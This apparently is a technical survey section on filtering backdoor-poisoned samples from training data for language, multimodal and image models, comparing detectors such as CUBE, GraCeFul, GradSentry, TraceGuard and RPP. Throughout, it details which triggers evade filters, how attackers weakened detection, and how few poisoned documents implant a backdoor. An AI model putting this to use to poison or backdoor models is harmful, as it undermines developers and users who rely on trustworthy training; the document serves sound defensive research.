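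Fine-tuning data for language and multimodal models has no classes, but activation clustering splits each class in two and spectral signatures compares each sample with its class average. A collection of questions and answers is a single pool that may contain history questions, recipes and computer code, and a filter could mistake any of these natural groups for poison.

The trigger can be a rare string such as "cf", a fixed sentence, or a style that runs through the whole text, such as the wording of the Bible. In image-text data, it can also be a concept, such as a kind of object in the picture. PatchSearch cuts out a patch and pastes it elsewhere, but a filter can't do this with a style.

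These models output text, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), which introduced a filter called GraCeFul, uses exact matching. This gives only a lower bound on accuracy and attack success, because an output with slightly different wording counts as a failure.

A language model is a classifier in the sense that it generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, selecting each from a fixed vocabulary. GraCeFul and its successor GradSentry both use the layer that makes this selection.

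### CUBE: clustering text

CUBE, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies latent separability to text. The defender trains a small encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, on the suspect data. CUBE then reduces the dimension of the vectors and clusters them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes the filter as clustering all the training data and removing the outliers.

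Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, ran CUBE on four question-answering datasets with 10% of the samples poisoned. It found at least 98.2% of the poison in every test, but it also flagged many clean samples. They report this as F1, a score that combines missed poison and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of poisoned samples found, FP the number of clean samples flagged, and FN the number of poisoned samples missed. In one test, CUBE found all 500 poisoned samples and had an F1 of 39.67%. The denominator must then be 1,000/0.3967, or about 2,521, so CUBE flagged about 1,521 of the 4,500 clean samples. Over all 16 tests, its false positive rate ranged from 9% to 48%.

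### Changing the words

Perturbation tests also have text versions. For text, STRIP alters words instead of blending images. RAP inserts a rare word and measures how far the probability of the original prediction falls. Both flag texts whose predictions hardly change.

In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP on three text-classification datasets with four attacks and four models. Its average AUROC was 52.9%, barely above chance, and it missed 85.3% of the triggered texts. One likely reason is that changing words in a short text can delete a rare-word trigger or disrupt a stylistic one, so predictions vary as much for poisoned texts as for clean ones.

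Hu and colleagues' own detector, MS, uses the model's internal representations instead. One part of its score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the average of clean ones after whitening. If clean samples have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point two units from the average is at distance 1 if it lies along the first direction and 4 if it lies along the second. The other part measures how the representation changes from layer to layer. MS had an average AUROC of 98.1%, missed 6.3% of triggered texts and flagged 5.9% of clean ones.

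MS screens inputs to a trained model, but a defender could score training samples the same way. MS needs verified clean samples to fit the distances and set the threshold.

ONION, another input screen, deletes words that make a text less predictable. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on WebQA, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, it reduced attack success for a rare-word trigger from 84.6% to 5.9%. But when the trigger was a Biblical writing style, attack success stayed above 92% on all four datasets, presumably because no single word made the text much less predictable.

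### GraCeFul: clustering gradients

A representation reflects how the model processes a sample, while a gradient shows how training on the sample would change the model. GraCeFul assumes that poisoned samples have similar gradients because they all teach the same link between a trigger and a response. (AGPD, the image filter, also uses gradients, but with respect to activations instead of weights.)

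GraCeFul works in four steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each training sample, without fine-tuning the model first.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient's grid of numbers as a sum of waves. Broad patterns then show up in the numbers for the slow waves.
3. Reduce the result to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.
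4. Group the samples by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every sample on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups.

The original tests used four question-answering datasets, only two of which supply a passage with each question, and three attacks that insert words or sentences. Zhao and colleagues reused these datasets and attacks, and added the Bible-style attack.

### GradSentry: the spread of a single gradient

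GradSentry also starts from each sample's gradient, but it doesn't compare the gradients with each other. It uses the gradient of the output layer's weight matrix, W. For a text of T tokens this is

G = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ, summed over t = 1 to T,

where p_t holds the model's predicted probabilities for token t, e_t has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else, and h_t is the representation at that position. Every token adds one term to the sum, and each term points in a single direction. If the terms mostly agree, the gradient is concentrated, and if they differ, it is spread out.

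To measure the spread, GradSentry keeps the first eighth of the matrix's rows and columns and computes the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Each one measures the size of the gradient along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The filter divides each value by their sum to get shares p_j = σ_j / Σσ, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j.

With only four singular values, a concentrated gradient might have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its entropy is

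0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.17.

Four equal shares of 0.25 have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible for four shares. GradSentry divides each entropy by the maximum, which is ln 4 in this example and ln 16 in the real filter. The two scores become 0.12 and 1, and GradSentry flags the sample with the high score.

The shares are calculated from the singular values themselves, although the size of a matrix is more often measured by their squares. With squares, the entropy of the concentrated example would be only about 0.003.

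Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score high because the model learns both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger from them. A clean sample mainly strengthens directions that the pretrained model already uses. Treating high scores as suspicious is specific to gradients. Hu and colleagues also compute singular values, but they do so for the changes between layers and treat a concentrated result as suspicious.

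A simpler explanation may be that the score partly detects answer length. In the formula, if the loss covers only the answer, a one-token answer adds a single term, and its entropy is essentially zero. Longer answers can spread the gradient over more directions. All the attacks in these tests used the same target text, an invitation to click a malicious link, which adds many tokens to a short answer. Testing a backdoor that replaces one short answer with another would help check this explanation.

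### Recall and false alarms

To choose a cut-off, GradSentry draws a smooth curve of how many samples have each score. If the curve has a peak for clean samples and another for poisoned ones, the cut-off is the lowest point between them. Otherwise, the cut-off is 0.7.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, with 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives the ranges of true and false positive rates across four attacks, in per cent. The false positive rates were calculated from the reported recall, F1 and dataset sizes.

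| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100 / 20–23 | 88.5–89.7 / 0 | 100 / 8–10 |
| FreebaseQA | 100 / 34–38 | 100 / 0 | 100 / under 0.1 |
| CoQA | 98.2–100 / 22–48 | 99.0–100 / 0 | 100 / under 0.1 |
| NQ | 100 / 9–42 | 98.4–99.6 / 0 | 100 / 0.5–0.6 |

With all three filters, attack success after retraining was 0% in every test except one with GraCeFul, where it was 0.3%. GraCeFul left 35 to 39 poisoned samples in WebQA, but these were too few to matter, so GradSentry's perfect recall made no measurable difference to safety in these tests.

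GradSentry's advantage is clearer on unpoisoned data. GraCeFul discarded 47.5% of clean WebQA and 22.4% of clean CoQA, even though it had flagged no clean samples when poison was present. With no poisoned group to find, its clustering apparently split the clean data. On average over the four datasets, CUBE discarded 26.6% of the data and GradSentry 2.8%, although GradSentry discarded 10.6% of WebQA.

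Zhao and colleagues also plotted the scores for six other models on FreebaseQA. Poisoned samples scored higher in every model. The best cut-off was about 0.70 for some models and 0.80 for others, so a fixed cut-off of 0.7 is a risky fallback.

The choice of layer also affects how well the automatic cut-off works. With a weight matrix from the middle of the network instead of the output layer, the best possible cut-off gave an F1 of 95.4%, but the automatic one gave 18.2%, the same as flagging the entire dataset. The scores still separated poisoned and clean samples well, but the automatic cut-off was in the wrong place.

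GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% on all four datasets under an attack meant to make poisoned gradients look like clean ones. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested an attack that minimises the entropy directly, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

### Very low poisoning rates

At a poisoning rate of 1%, a dataset of 5,000 samples contains 50 poisoned ones. A clustering filter has to detect them as a group, but 50 ordinary questions about the same film may form a group of similar size. GradSentry's score for a sample depends only on that sample and the pretrained model, so the number of other poisoned samples doesn't affect it.

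Other tests confirm that CUBE works poorly when only a small share of the data is poisoned. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), six dirty-label attacks each poisoned 0.3% of a set of film-review sentences. CUBE lowered attack success by only 2 to 6 percentage points, from 95.6% to 92.2% for the strongest attack. STRIP did about as badly.

Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry found all the poisoned samples at every rate. At rates up to 5%, its average F1 was 82.4%. Because it missed none, this means roughly three in ten flagged samples were clean. The proportion of clean samples among those flagged was probably much higher on WebQA. If the false positive rate stayed near 9%, GradSentry would flag about 300 clean samples in a run with 34 poisoned ones.

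The scores seem to remain useful at low poisoning rates, at least down to 1% on Llama-2. The cut-off depends more on the rate because it is set from the whole dataset's scores, and a few dozen poisoned samples may not produce a visible second peak. Nobody has compared GradSentry with CUBE at 0.3% on the same data.

GradSentry also outperforms the clustering filters when most of the data is poisoned, because those filters treat the smaller group as poison. At poisoning rates above 50%, GradSentry's average F1 was 98.8%, while CUBE and GraCeFul scored 50% or less.

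### TraceGuard: image and text neighbours

Multimodal models learn from images paired with captions, questions or answers. An obvious filter compares each image with its own text, but an attacker can choose pairs that match. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, compare each pair with the rest of the dataset instead. Their filter uses CLIP's image and text encoders to find each sample's ten nearest neighbours by image and its ten nearest by text, and computes six features:

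- **Image-to-text support** is the average similarity between the sample's text and the texts of its image neighbours. A low value is suspicious.
- **Text-to-image support** is the same measure in the other direction.
- **Neighbour disagreement** compares two short walks through the data, one that steps to an image neighbour and then a text neighbour, and one that takes the steps in the opposite order. It is high when the walks end at different samples.
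- **The support gap** is high when a sample resembles its neighbours in one medium but not in the other.
- **Phrase frequency** is the share of the dataset that contains the sample's most common phrase.
- **Erasure gain** is the largest increase in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase.

Suppose the images nearest to a photograph have an average similarity of 0.8 to it, but their captions have an average similarity of only 0.3 to its caption. The image side of the support gap is then 0.5. If deleting one phrase from the caption raises the average caption similarity to 0.6, the erasure gain is 0.3, which suggests that the phrase doesn't belong with the picture.

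TraceGuard turns these features into five rankings and, for each sample, counts how many rankings place it in the top tenth. It picks the ranking whose top samples have the highest counts and uses it to form a first group of suspicious samples. It then looks for an uncommon phrase that many samples in the group share, or a sharp drop in the feature values, and may use either to redraw the group. TraceGuard doesn't require the poisoning rate as an input.

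### Why agreement should be hard to avoid

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide many oddities in individual samples, but the poisoned samples must still push the model towards the same behaviour. Let ΔJ be the increase in that behaviour and κ the smallest increase that counts as success. To a first approximation,

ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z),

where I(z) is the influence of poisoned samples that share pattern z, such as a trigger, ε is the poisoning rate, and R is whatever the approximation leaves out. If the attack succeeds and R is smaller than κ in size, then at least one of m patterns must satisfy

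I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (εm).

With κ = 0.5, |R| = 0.1, two patterns and a poisoning rate of 1%, at least one pattern must have an influence of 20 or more. Lowering the poisoning rate to 0.1% raises this minimum to 200.

For a linear layer, the similarity of two samples' gradients is the similarity of their representations multiplied by the similarity of their output errors. Samples alike in both ways reinforce each other. An attacker who makes the poisoned samples less alike should therefore also weaken the attack.

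The argument is about gradients in the model that the defender will train, but TraceGuard measures neighbours in a separate, fixed model, so Li and colleagues treat the link between the two as a prediction to test. They weakened five attacks without changing the poisoning rate and found that stronger attacks moved the features further from their clean values. However, no single feature was enough. At a 5% false positive rate, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the poison in the Shadowcast attack, but the best feature for the BadCLIP attack caught only 28%. The five rankings share features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent tests.

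### TraceGuard's results

Li and colleagues tested their filter, TraceGuard, on 19 combinations of attack and training setup. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Of three competing filters, VDC, which looks for inconsistencies between an image and its text, removed the largest share of poisoned samples, 46.9%, along with 23.0% of the clean ones. For models trained on the data TraceGuard filtered, attack success (or a similar measure) was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases and at most 10% in 17.

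High recall was not enough to stop one attack, ToxicTextCLIP. The filter removed 91.3% of the poisoned samples, but the attack success rate stayed above 90%. In a separate run, removing all the poisoned samples lowered the rate to 1.6%.

In another case, Shadowcast, filtering lowered accuracy on the ordinary task by about 18 points. Accuracy was no better when Li and colleagues removed only the detected poison and kept every clean sample, so false positives don't explain the loss. The poisoned samples had apparently helped with the ordinary task as well.

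Attackers had mixed results when they altered their samples to weaken the relationships that TraceGuard measures. For BadCLIP++, one such change cut recall from 100% to 1%, but as expected, it also cut the attack's unfiltered success rate from 87.4% to 8.1%. For an attack with a trigger word in the text, recall fell to 12.7% while the attack stayed at least as strong on average, and its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

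TraceGuard also depends on details that have nothing to do with the attacker:

- With one version of CLIP as the encoder, recall for BadCLIP++ was 100%. With another, it was 1%.
- In tests that varied the poisoning rate, the filter found none of the BadCLIP++ poison at any of four rates below 5%. The rate alone can't be the reason, because the main test, in which it found everything, had a rate of about 0.3%. The mix of clean samples probably matters too.
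- On datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the samples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. In the mixed dataset, it discarded 41% of the samples from one web collection and 6% of those from a more uniform set of photographs.

The last result is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a dataset is poisoned. TraceGuard's rules always select a group of samples to remove, so a large group isn't evidence of an attack.

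### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A more general approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to look for any sample that a model processes in an unusual way, without assuming a trigger. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on models in which names work much like triggers. The models were trained to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one list, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from another, such as Bob.

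The team fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of several tasks. They fitted the detectors to trusted data, which were easy questions with Alice-like names, then scored harder questions with names the detectors had not seen. One detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted activations. Others use attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced.

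The table gives AUROC in per cent, first averaged over the detectors and then for the best one.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4 / 100 | 93.2 / 100 |
| Squaring | 96.2 / 97.6 | 97.1 / 100 |
| Population of a city | 90.9 / 98.7 | 49.4 / 58.1 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 80.4 / 95.2 | 52.4 / 58.3 |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8 / 76.0 | 52.8 / 74.1 |

Detection was easy on arithmetic but close to chance on some other tasks, and no detector worked on every task and model. This is partly because Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, which left little to detect. But detection was also poor for population and sentiment, where Llama did learn the rules.

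Trying more activation-based detectors is unlikely to help much. Their performance was almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers (0.97 to 0.99), so they succeeded and failed together. Attribution patching gave more independent results, but simply combining it with activations didn't improve performance.

Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test data, as a filter can with the whole suspect dataset. A method based on SPECTRE, which looks for directions in which the test data varies more than the trusted data, averaged 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama. The best detectors fitted to trusted data alone averaged 85.2% and 76.2%. EleutherAI, the research group that did this work, also reports in a post that evaluating whole batches worked better than considering samples one at a time. GradSentry's success with scoring samples individually may therefore not generalise.

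All these detectors need trusted data, so they are not fully unsupervised. GradSentry and TraceGuard need no verified samples, but the defender has to trust the pretrained model they rely on.

In the original datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by checking for that name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for normal prompts and 16 for anomalous ones, detection became much harder on many tasks and easier only on modular addition. Tests that repeat a single fixed trigger may overstate a detector's performance in the same way.

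## Deciding how many samples to remove

A suspicion score ranks the samples, but the defender still has to choose a cutoff. Even when a filter has low error rates, most of the samples it removes can be clean.

Suppose 500 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, and a filter has a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. It removes 0.95 × 500 = 475 poisoned samples and 0.05 × 49,500 = 2,475 clean ones. Only 16% of the removed samples are poisoned, and 25 poisoned samples stay in the data. In general, the poisoned share of what a filter removes is

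TPR × ε / (TPR × ε + FPR × (1 − ε)).

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the same filter would remove about 53 clean samples for every poisoned one.

Even a perfect ranking discards clean data if too many samples are removed. When Khaddaj and colleagues removed the top 10% of a dataset with 750 poisoned images, they discarded at least 4,250 clean images, or 8.6% of the clean data.

### Five ways to set the cut-off

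The table shows what five common rules would do to a dataset of 50,000 images with no poison in it.

| Rule | What it presumes | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a fixed share, such as 10% | All the poison fits within that share | 5,000 |
| Remove 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples | The assumed number is not too low | 750, if the defender assumes 500 |
| Cut at a gap in the scores | Clean and poisoned scores form separate groups | Anywhere from none to about half |
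| Remove scores far above the median | Most samples are clean, and their scores have a known shape | About 68 for a bell curve, 2,940 for an exponential curve |
| Calibrate on verified clean samples | Those samples represent the clean data | About 2,970 at a 5% setting |

Removing a fixed share of the samples is simple, and it can do little harm when data is plentiful. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports removing 10% of a poisoned collection of about three million captioned images without much effect on clean performance. But if clean and poisoned samples have overlapping scores, no share separates them perfectly. Zhao and Wressnegger found that after training, some clean samples have a loss as low as that of poisoned ones.

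Spectral signatures and SPECTRE remove 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples the defender assumes. If the defender assumes 500 and there are 2,000, the filter removes 750 samples, so at least 1,250 poisoned samples remain. Spectral signatures applies the rule to every class, so with ten classes it removes 7,500 samples in total rather than the 750 in the table.

Some filters set the cutoff using gaps or density in the scores. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) describes a score that clusters around zero for clean samples and away from zero for poisoned ones, so a filter can cut between the two clusters. GradSentry likewise looks for a valley between two peaks. Yuan and colleagues decide when AGPD should stop by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the score distribution changes between rounds. These rules adapt to the amount of poison, but a clustering algorithm may split clean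 data when there is no poison. GraCeFul discarded almost half of one clean dataset this way.

**Distance from the median.** The defender can remove samples whose scores are far above the median. A few extreme scores barely move the median, so poison can't easily shift this cut-off. To set it, the defender takes the median distance of the scores from their median and multiplies it by 1.48, which gives the standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. A cut-off three of these robust standard deviations above the median removes 0.135% of samples if the scores follow a bell curve, and 5.9% if they follow an exponential curve, which has a longer tail. The share of clean samples removed therefore depends on the shape of their scores, which the defender may not know. The rule also fails once poison makes up half of the group, because the median can then be a poisoned sample's score.

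**Calibration.** The defender scores a set of verified clean samples and sets the cut-off so that few of them are flagged. Suppose low scores are suspicious, there are 100 calibration samples, and the cut-off is their sixth-lowest score. A new clean sample's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks among the calibration scores, so it falls at or below the cut-off with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. This method, called conformal prediction, needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

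The 5.9% is an average over possible calibration sets. With sets of 100, the true false positive rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, or 1,170 images out of 50,000. So 500 more flagged images than expected would be weak evidence of poison.

### How much poison can stay behind

A filter that removes 95% of the poisoned samples leaves 25 if there were 500 and 250 if there were 5,000. The retrained model learns from the poisoned samples that remain, so their number matters more than the share removed. To leave at most m of P poisoned samples, a filter needs a true positive rate of at least 1 − m/P.

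*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) shows that a high removal rate can be misleading. Its filter removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. But removing 99% of the poison still left 54 recordings, and a few dozen were enough to make attack success rise sharply. With the same amount of poison, removing 98% would leave about 108.

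Backdoor attacks on image classifiers have also worked with few poisoned samples. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports an effective backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 25 to 50 poisoned images, where earlier attacks of the same kind usually needed several hundred. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, needed only 18 for an attack success rate above 95% on a version of a handwritten-digit dataset in which one class was 200 times larger than the others. For models that learn from images and captions, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports 50% attack success when one sample in 10,000 was poisoned, which would be 300 in a collection of three million pairs.

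Other attacks need more poisoned samples. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that backdoors failed after retraining when only tens of poisoned images or fewer remained. In Tran and colleagues' examples, poisoning 10% of a class produced a backdoor that worked on about 90% of triggered images, but poisoning 5% did not. Results also varied for the filters described earlier. About 32 remaining poisoned images kept a backdoor working in Wang and colleagues' test, while 732 were almost harmless in one of Jin and colleagues' tests.

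The number of poisoned samples needed to implant a backdoor depends on the trigger, the training settings and which poisoned samples remain after filtering. A measured minimum applies only to the attacks tested. A stronger attack may need fewer samples, so a defender can't assume that leaving 25 in the training set is safe.

### The limit in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models in that group trained on far more clean text. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned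 documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. It is therefore hard to tell whether a poisoning rate of 0.0035% is safer than one of 0.1% without knowing the size of the dataset.

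Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Attack success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The training settings had a larger effect. In a dataset of 1,000, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate (the size of each training step) fell to a sixteenth of its highest value. A defender who changes the learning rate after filtering may change how many leftover poisoned samples are enough for the attack to work.

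At this scale, false positives are the harder problem. The largest model's training data contained 260 billion tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If clean documents had the same average length, there would be about 155 million of them. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard about 1.5 million clean documents to find at most 250 poisoned ones. It would have to remove 60% of the poisoned documents to leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed.

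These experiments measured whether the model learns a backdoor, but later training can weaken it. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, 100 examples brought attack success below 30%. They don't claim that any of their attacks would survive a developer's usual safety training.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) taught a model with 360 million parameters secret one-token responses by poisoning only 0.003% of the training tokens. It measured success by the probability that a model that had never seen the poisoned data would behave the same way by chance, which was as low as 10⁻¹⁴. This is strong evidence that the poison left a trace, but it doesn't mean that an attacker could reliably control the output.

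### Which clean samples go first

False positives are rarely spread evenly across the clean data. Filters tend to remove unusual images first, such as those of rare dog breeds, and these can be more useful for training than an equal number of typical images.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman says that a model memorises a training sample if it predicts the sample's label after training on it, but probably wouldn't if the sample were missing from the training set. Real datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical cases, with too few examples of each for the model to learn a rule, so the model may have to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy.

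Suppose 1,000 unusual kinds of image each make up one in 50,000 of the images a model will be used on. A training set of 50,000 images contains, on average, about one example of each kind, which together make up 2% of the data. If a filter removes all of them, the model will have no training examples of the kinds that make up 2% of its future inputs. If the filter removes 1,000 common images instead, many similar images remain, and accuracy should hardly change.

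Some rare samples don't matter, but a learner can't tell which ones. A kind of image that appears once may come up again about once in every 50,000 images, or practically never. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) uses this to show that a learner may have to memorise useless samples along with useful ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, notes that mislabelled samples are also statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training. A filter that removes whatever looks atypical will discard the useful examples along with the mislabelled ones.

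*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists two of the conditions for Feldman's argument: rare groups make up a significant part of the data, for example 5% to 10%, and few labels are wrong. If many labels are wrong, memorising rare samples can lower accuracy, and removing them may help.

The filtering experiments described so far don't measure this loss directly, because none compares accuracy on rare subgroups before and after filtering. Overall accuracy can hide it. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. In one test of HARVEY, overall accuracy fell by about that much after the method discarded some 4,000 clean images. That drop could have been spread over the whole dataset or concentrated in a few small groups.

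### Unbalanced classes

Most of these experiments use benchmarks whose classes are the same size, but real datasets often have classes of different sizes. Lin and colleagues made unbalanced versions of several benchmarks to test how well filters work on them. In one version of CIFAR-10, one class kept all 5,000 images and the other nine had 25 each, an imbalance ratio of 200.

Several cut-off rules work poorly when some classes are small. Removing 375 images from every class, as in the earlier example of spectral signatures, would delete all nine small classes. Stability tests can fail because a model trained on such imbalanced data tends to predict the large class, so it may keep giving that label when an image changes, whether or not the image is poisoned.

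The table shows results for BadNets, the small-patch attack, on CIFAR-10. The attacker relabelled images from small classes as the large class. Each pair gives the true and false positive rates as percentages.

| Filter | Balanced | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 / 5.6 | 29.7 / 5.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Activation clustering | 97.8 / 2.8 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
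| ASSET | 89.9 / 17.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.3 |
| SCALE-UP | 100 / 19.3 | 90.7 / 45.3 | 67.3 / 54.1 |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4 / 4.5 | 85.4 / 12.0 | 51.7 / 17.8 |
| RPP | 98.5 / 5.9 | 100 / 9.2 | 83.3 / 14.3 |

Some of the decline may come from the smaller number of poisoned images rather than the imbalance, because the unbalanced datasets are also much smaller. If the poisoning rate was 0.3%, as in several of Lin and colleagues' other tests, the balanced dataset had 150 poisoned images and the one with an imbalance ratio of 200 had about 16. Geometric filters perform poorly with so few poisoned images even when the classes are equal in size.

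RPP, the filter that Lin and colleagues propose, stands for randomized probability perturbation. It trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image, and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change:

ΔP(x) = average over noise η of max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + η)|,

where p_k is the probability of class k and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose the model gives a horse with a red square a 98% probability of being an aeroplane, and three noisy copies get 95%, 97% and 96%. If no other class changes more, the score is (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02)/3 = 0.02. A clean horse whose top probability falls from 90% to 40%, 55% and 25% scores 0.5. As in STRIP and SCALE-UP, the stable image is the suspicious one.

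RPP sets its cut-off with the calibration method described above, usually using 100 verified clean images and a 5% setting. The cut-off adapts to the model, and was about 0.5 for balanced data and about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200, where the model's predictions hardly changed even for clean images.

Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, RPP found 94.9% of the poison in balanced data and flagged 9.1% of the clean images. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it found 59.2% and flagged 13.0%, while the best of the twelve other methods, IBD-PSC, found 43.2% and flagged 24.2%. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally unbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, RPP found 74.8% to 87.1% of the poison across six attacks and flagged 10.9% to 24.3% of the clean images.

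### What RPP's guarantees cover

RPP comes with a bound on false positives and a certificate for detecting poison. With n calibration images and a setting of α, the false positive rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), which is 6.0% for α = 5% and n = 100. Lin and colleagues checked this bound on clean images held out from the same pool as the calibration set and reported rates of 4.0% to 5.5%. They describe these rates as 95th percentiles over 300 repetitions, but by their formula the 95th percentile should be about 10%, so the numbers look more like averages.

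In the main tests, the false positive rate reached 31.2%. The bound holds only if the calibration images are interchangeable with the clean images under inspection, and they may not have been. A balanced calibration set doesn't represent an unbalanced dataset, and the preliminary model has trained on the images it inspects. When Lin and colleagues gave the calibration set the same imbalance as the training data, the highest rate in a similar set of tests was 13.7%, still more than twice the bound.

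The certificate concerns the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, which is the length of the change it makes to the pixel values. According to the theorem, RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned image if

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p_t)).

Here p is the model's probability for the target class when the trigger is present, p_t is an upper limit on the probability that the model chooses that class for a noisy image without the trigger, and ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, p_t = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the trigger's size must be at least 1.26.

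But the proof doesn't establish this guarantee. It shows that the score of a poisoned image is at least

p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_t) + ‖δ‖/σ).

RPP flags samples with low scores, so a guarantee of detection would need an upper bound on the score, but the theorem gives a lower bound. For a trigger of size 1 in the same example, the score is at least 0.60, so RPP with a cut-off of 0.5 must miss it. For a trigger of size 2, the score is at least 0.23, so it could be 0.3, which RPP would flag, or 0.7, which it would miss. The proof reaches the stated condition by assuming that the score is below ζ, which Lin and colleagues estimate with the detection cut-off itself. The theorem therefore shows which triggers are too small for RPP to detect, but it doesn't guarantee that RPP will detect larger ones.

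Lin and colleagues report that RPP certified 84.5% to 100% of poisoned samples across four datasets. Those figures are better treated as experimental detection rates. A defender also couldn't compute the certificate for a suspect image, because the calculation requires the trigger.

The analysis also excludes attacks with several triggers or target classes and attackers who can poison the calibration set. Lin and colleagues did test triggers smaller than those in their certification tests, poisoning 10% of the data so that the backdoor still worked. RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned samples in balanced data but only 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200.

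They also warn that an unrepresentative calibration set may cause uneven false positives, especially for underrepresented groups. A single cut-off controls only the average false positive rate over all clean images, so it could flag 4% of a large class and half of a small one. A separate cut-off for each class would prevent this, but achieving a 5% false positive rate would then take at least 19 verified images per class, since 1/(19 + 1) = 5%. In the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the small classes have only 25 training images each.

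## Checking the filtered dataset when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and clean accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor. They can still run several indirect checks, starting with the samples the filter removed.

### Testing the new model on the removed samples

If the filter removed some images of horses with red squares, the defender already has images that contain the trigger. The defender can run these images through the model trained on the filtered data and compare its predictions with their labels. Someone also has to look at the images, because the same prediction can have different explanations.

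| New model's prediction | What the picture shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the label | Something other than the label | Dirty-label poison that no longer works, or an honest labelling mistake |
| Matches the label | Something other than the label | The backdoor may have survived |
| Matches the label | What the label says | A false positive, or clean-label poison |
| Differs from the label | What the label says | A difficult clean sample that the model needed |

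This check could have exposed the failure in Wang and colleagues' test, where the filter removed about 968 poisoned images but missed about 32, which kept the backdoor working. The new model would probably have given most of the removed images the attacker's label.

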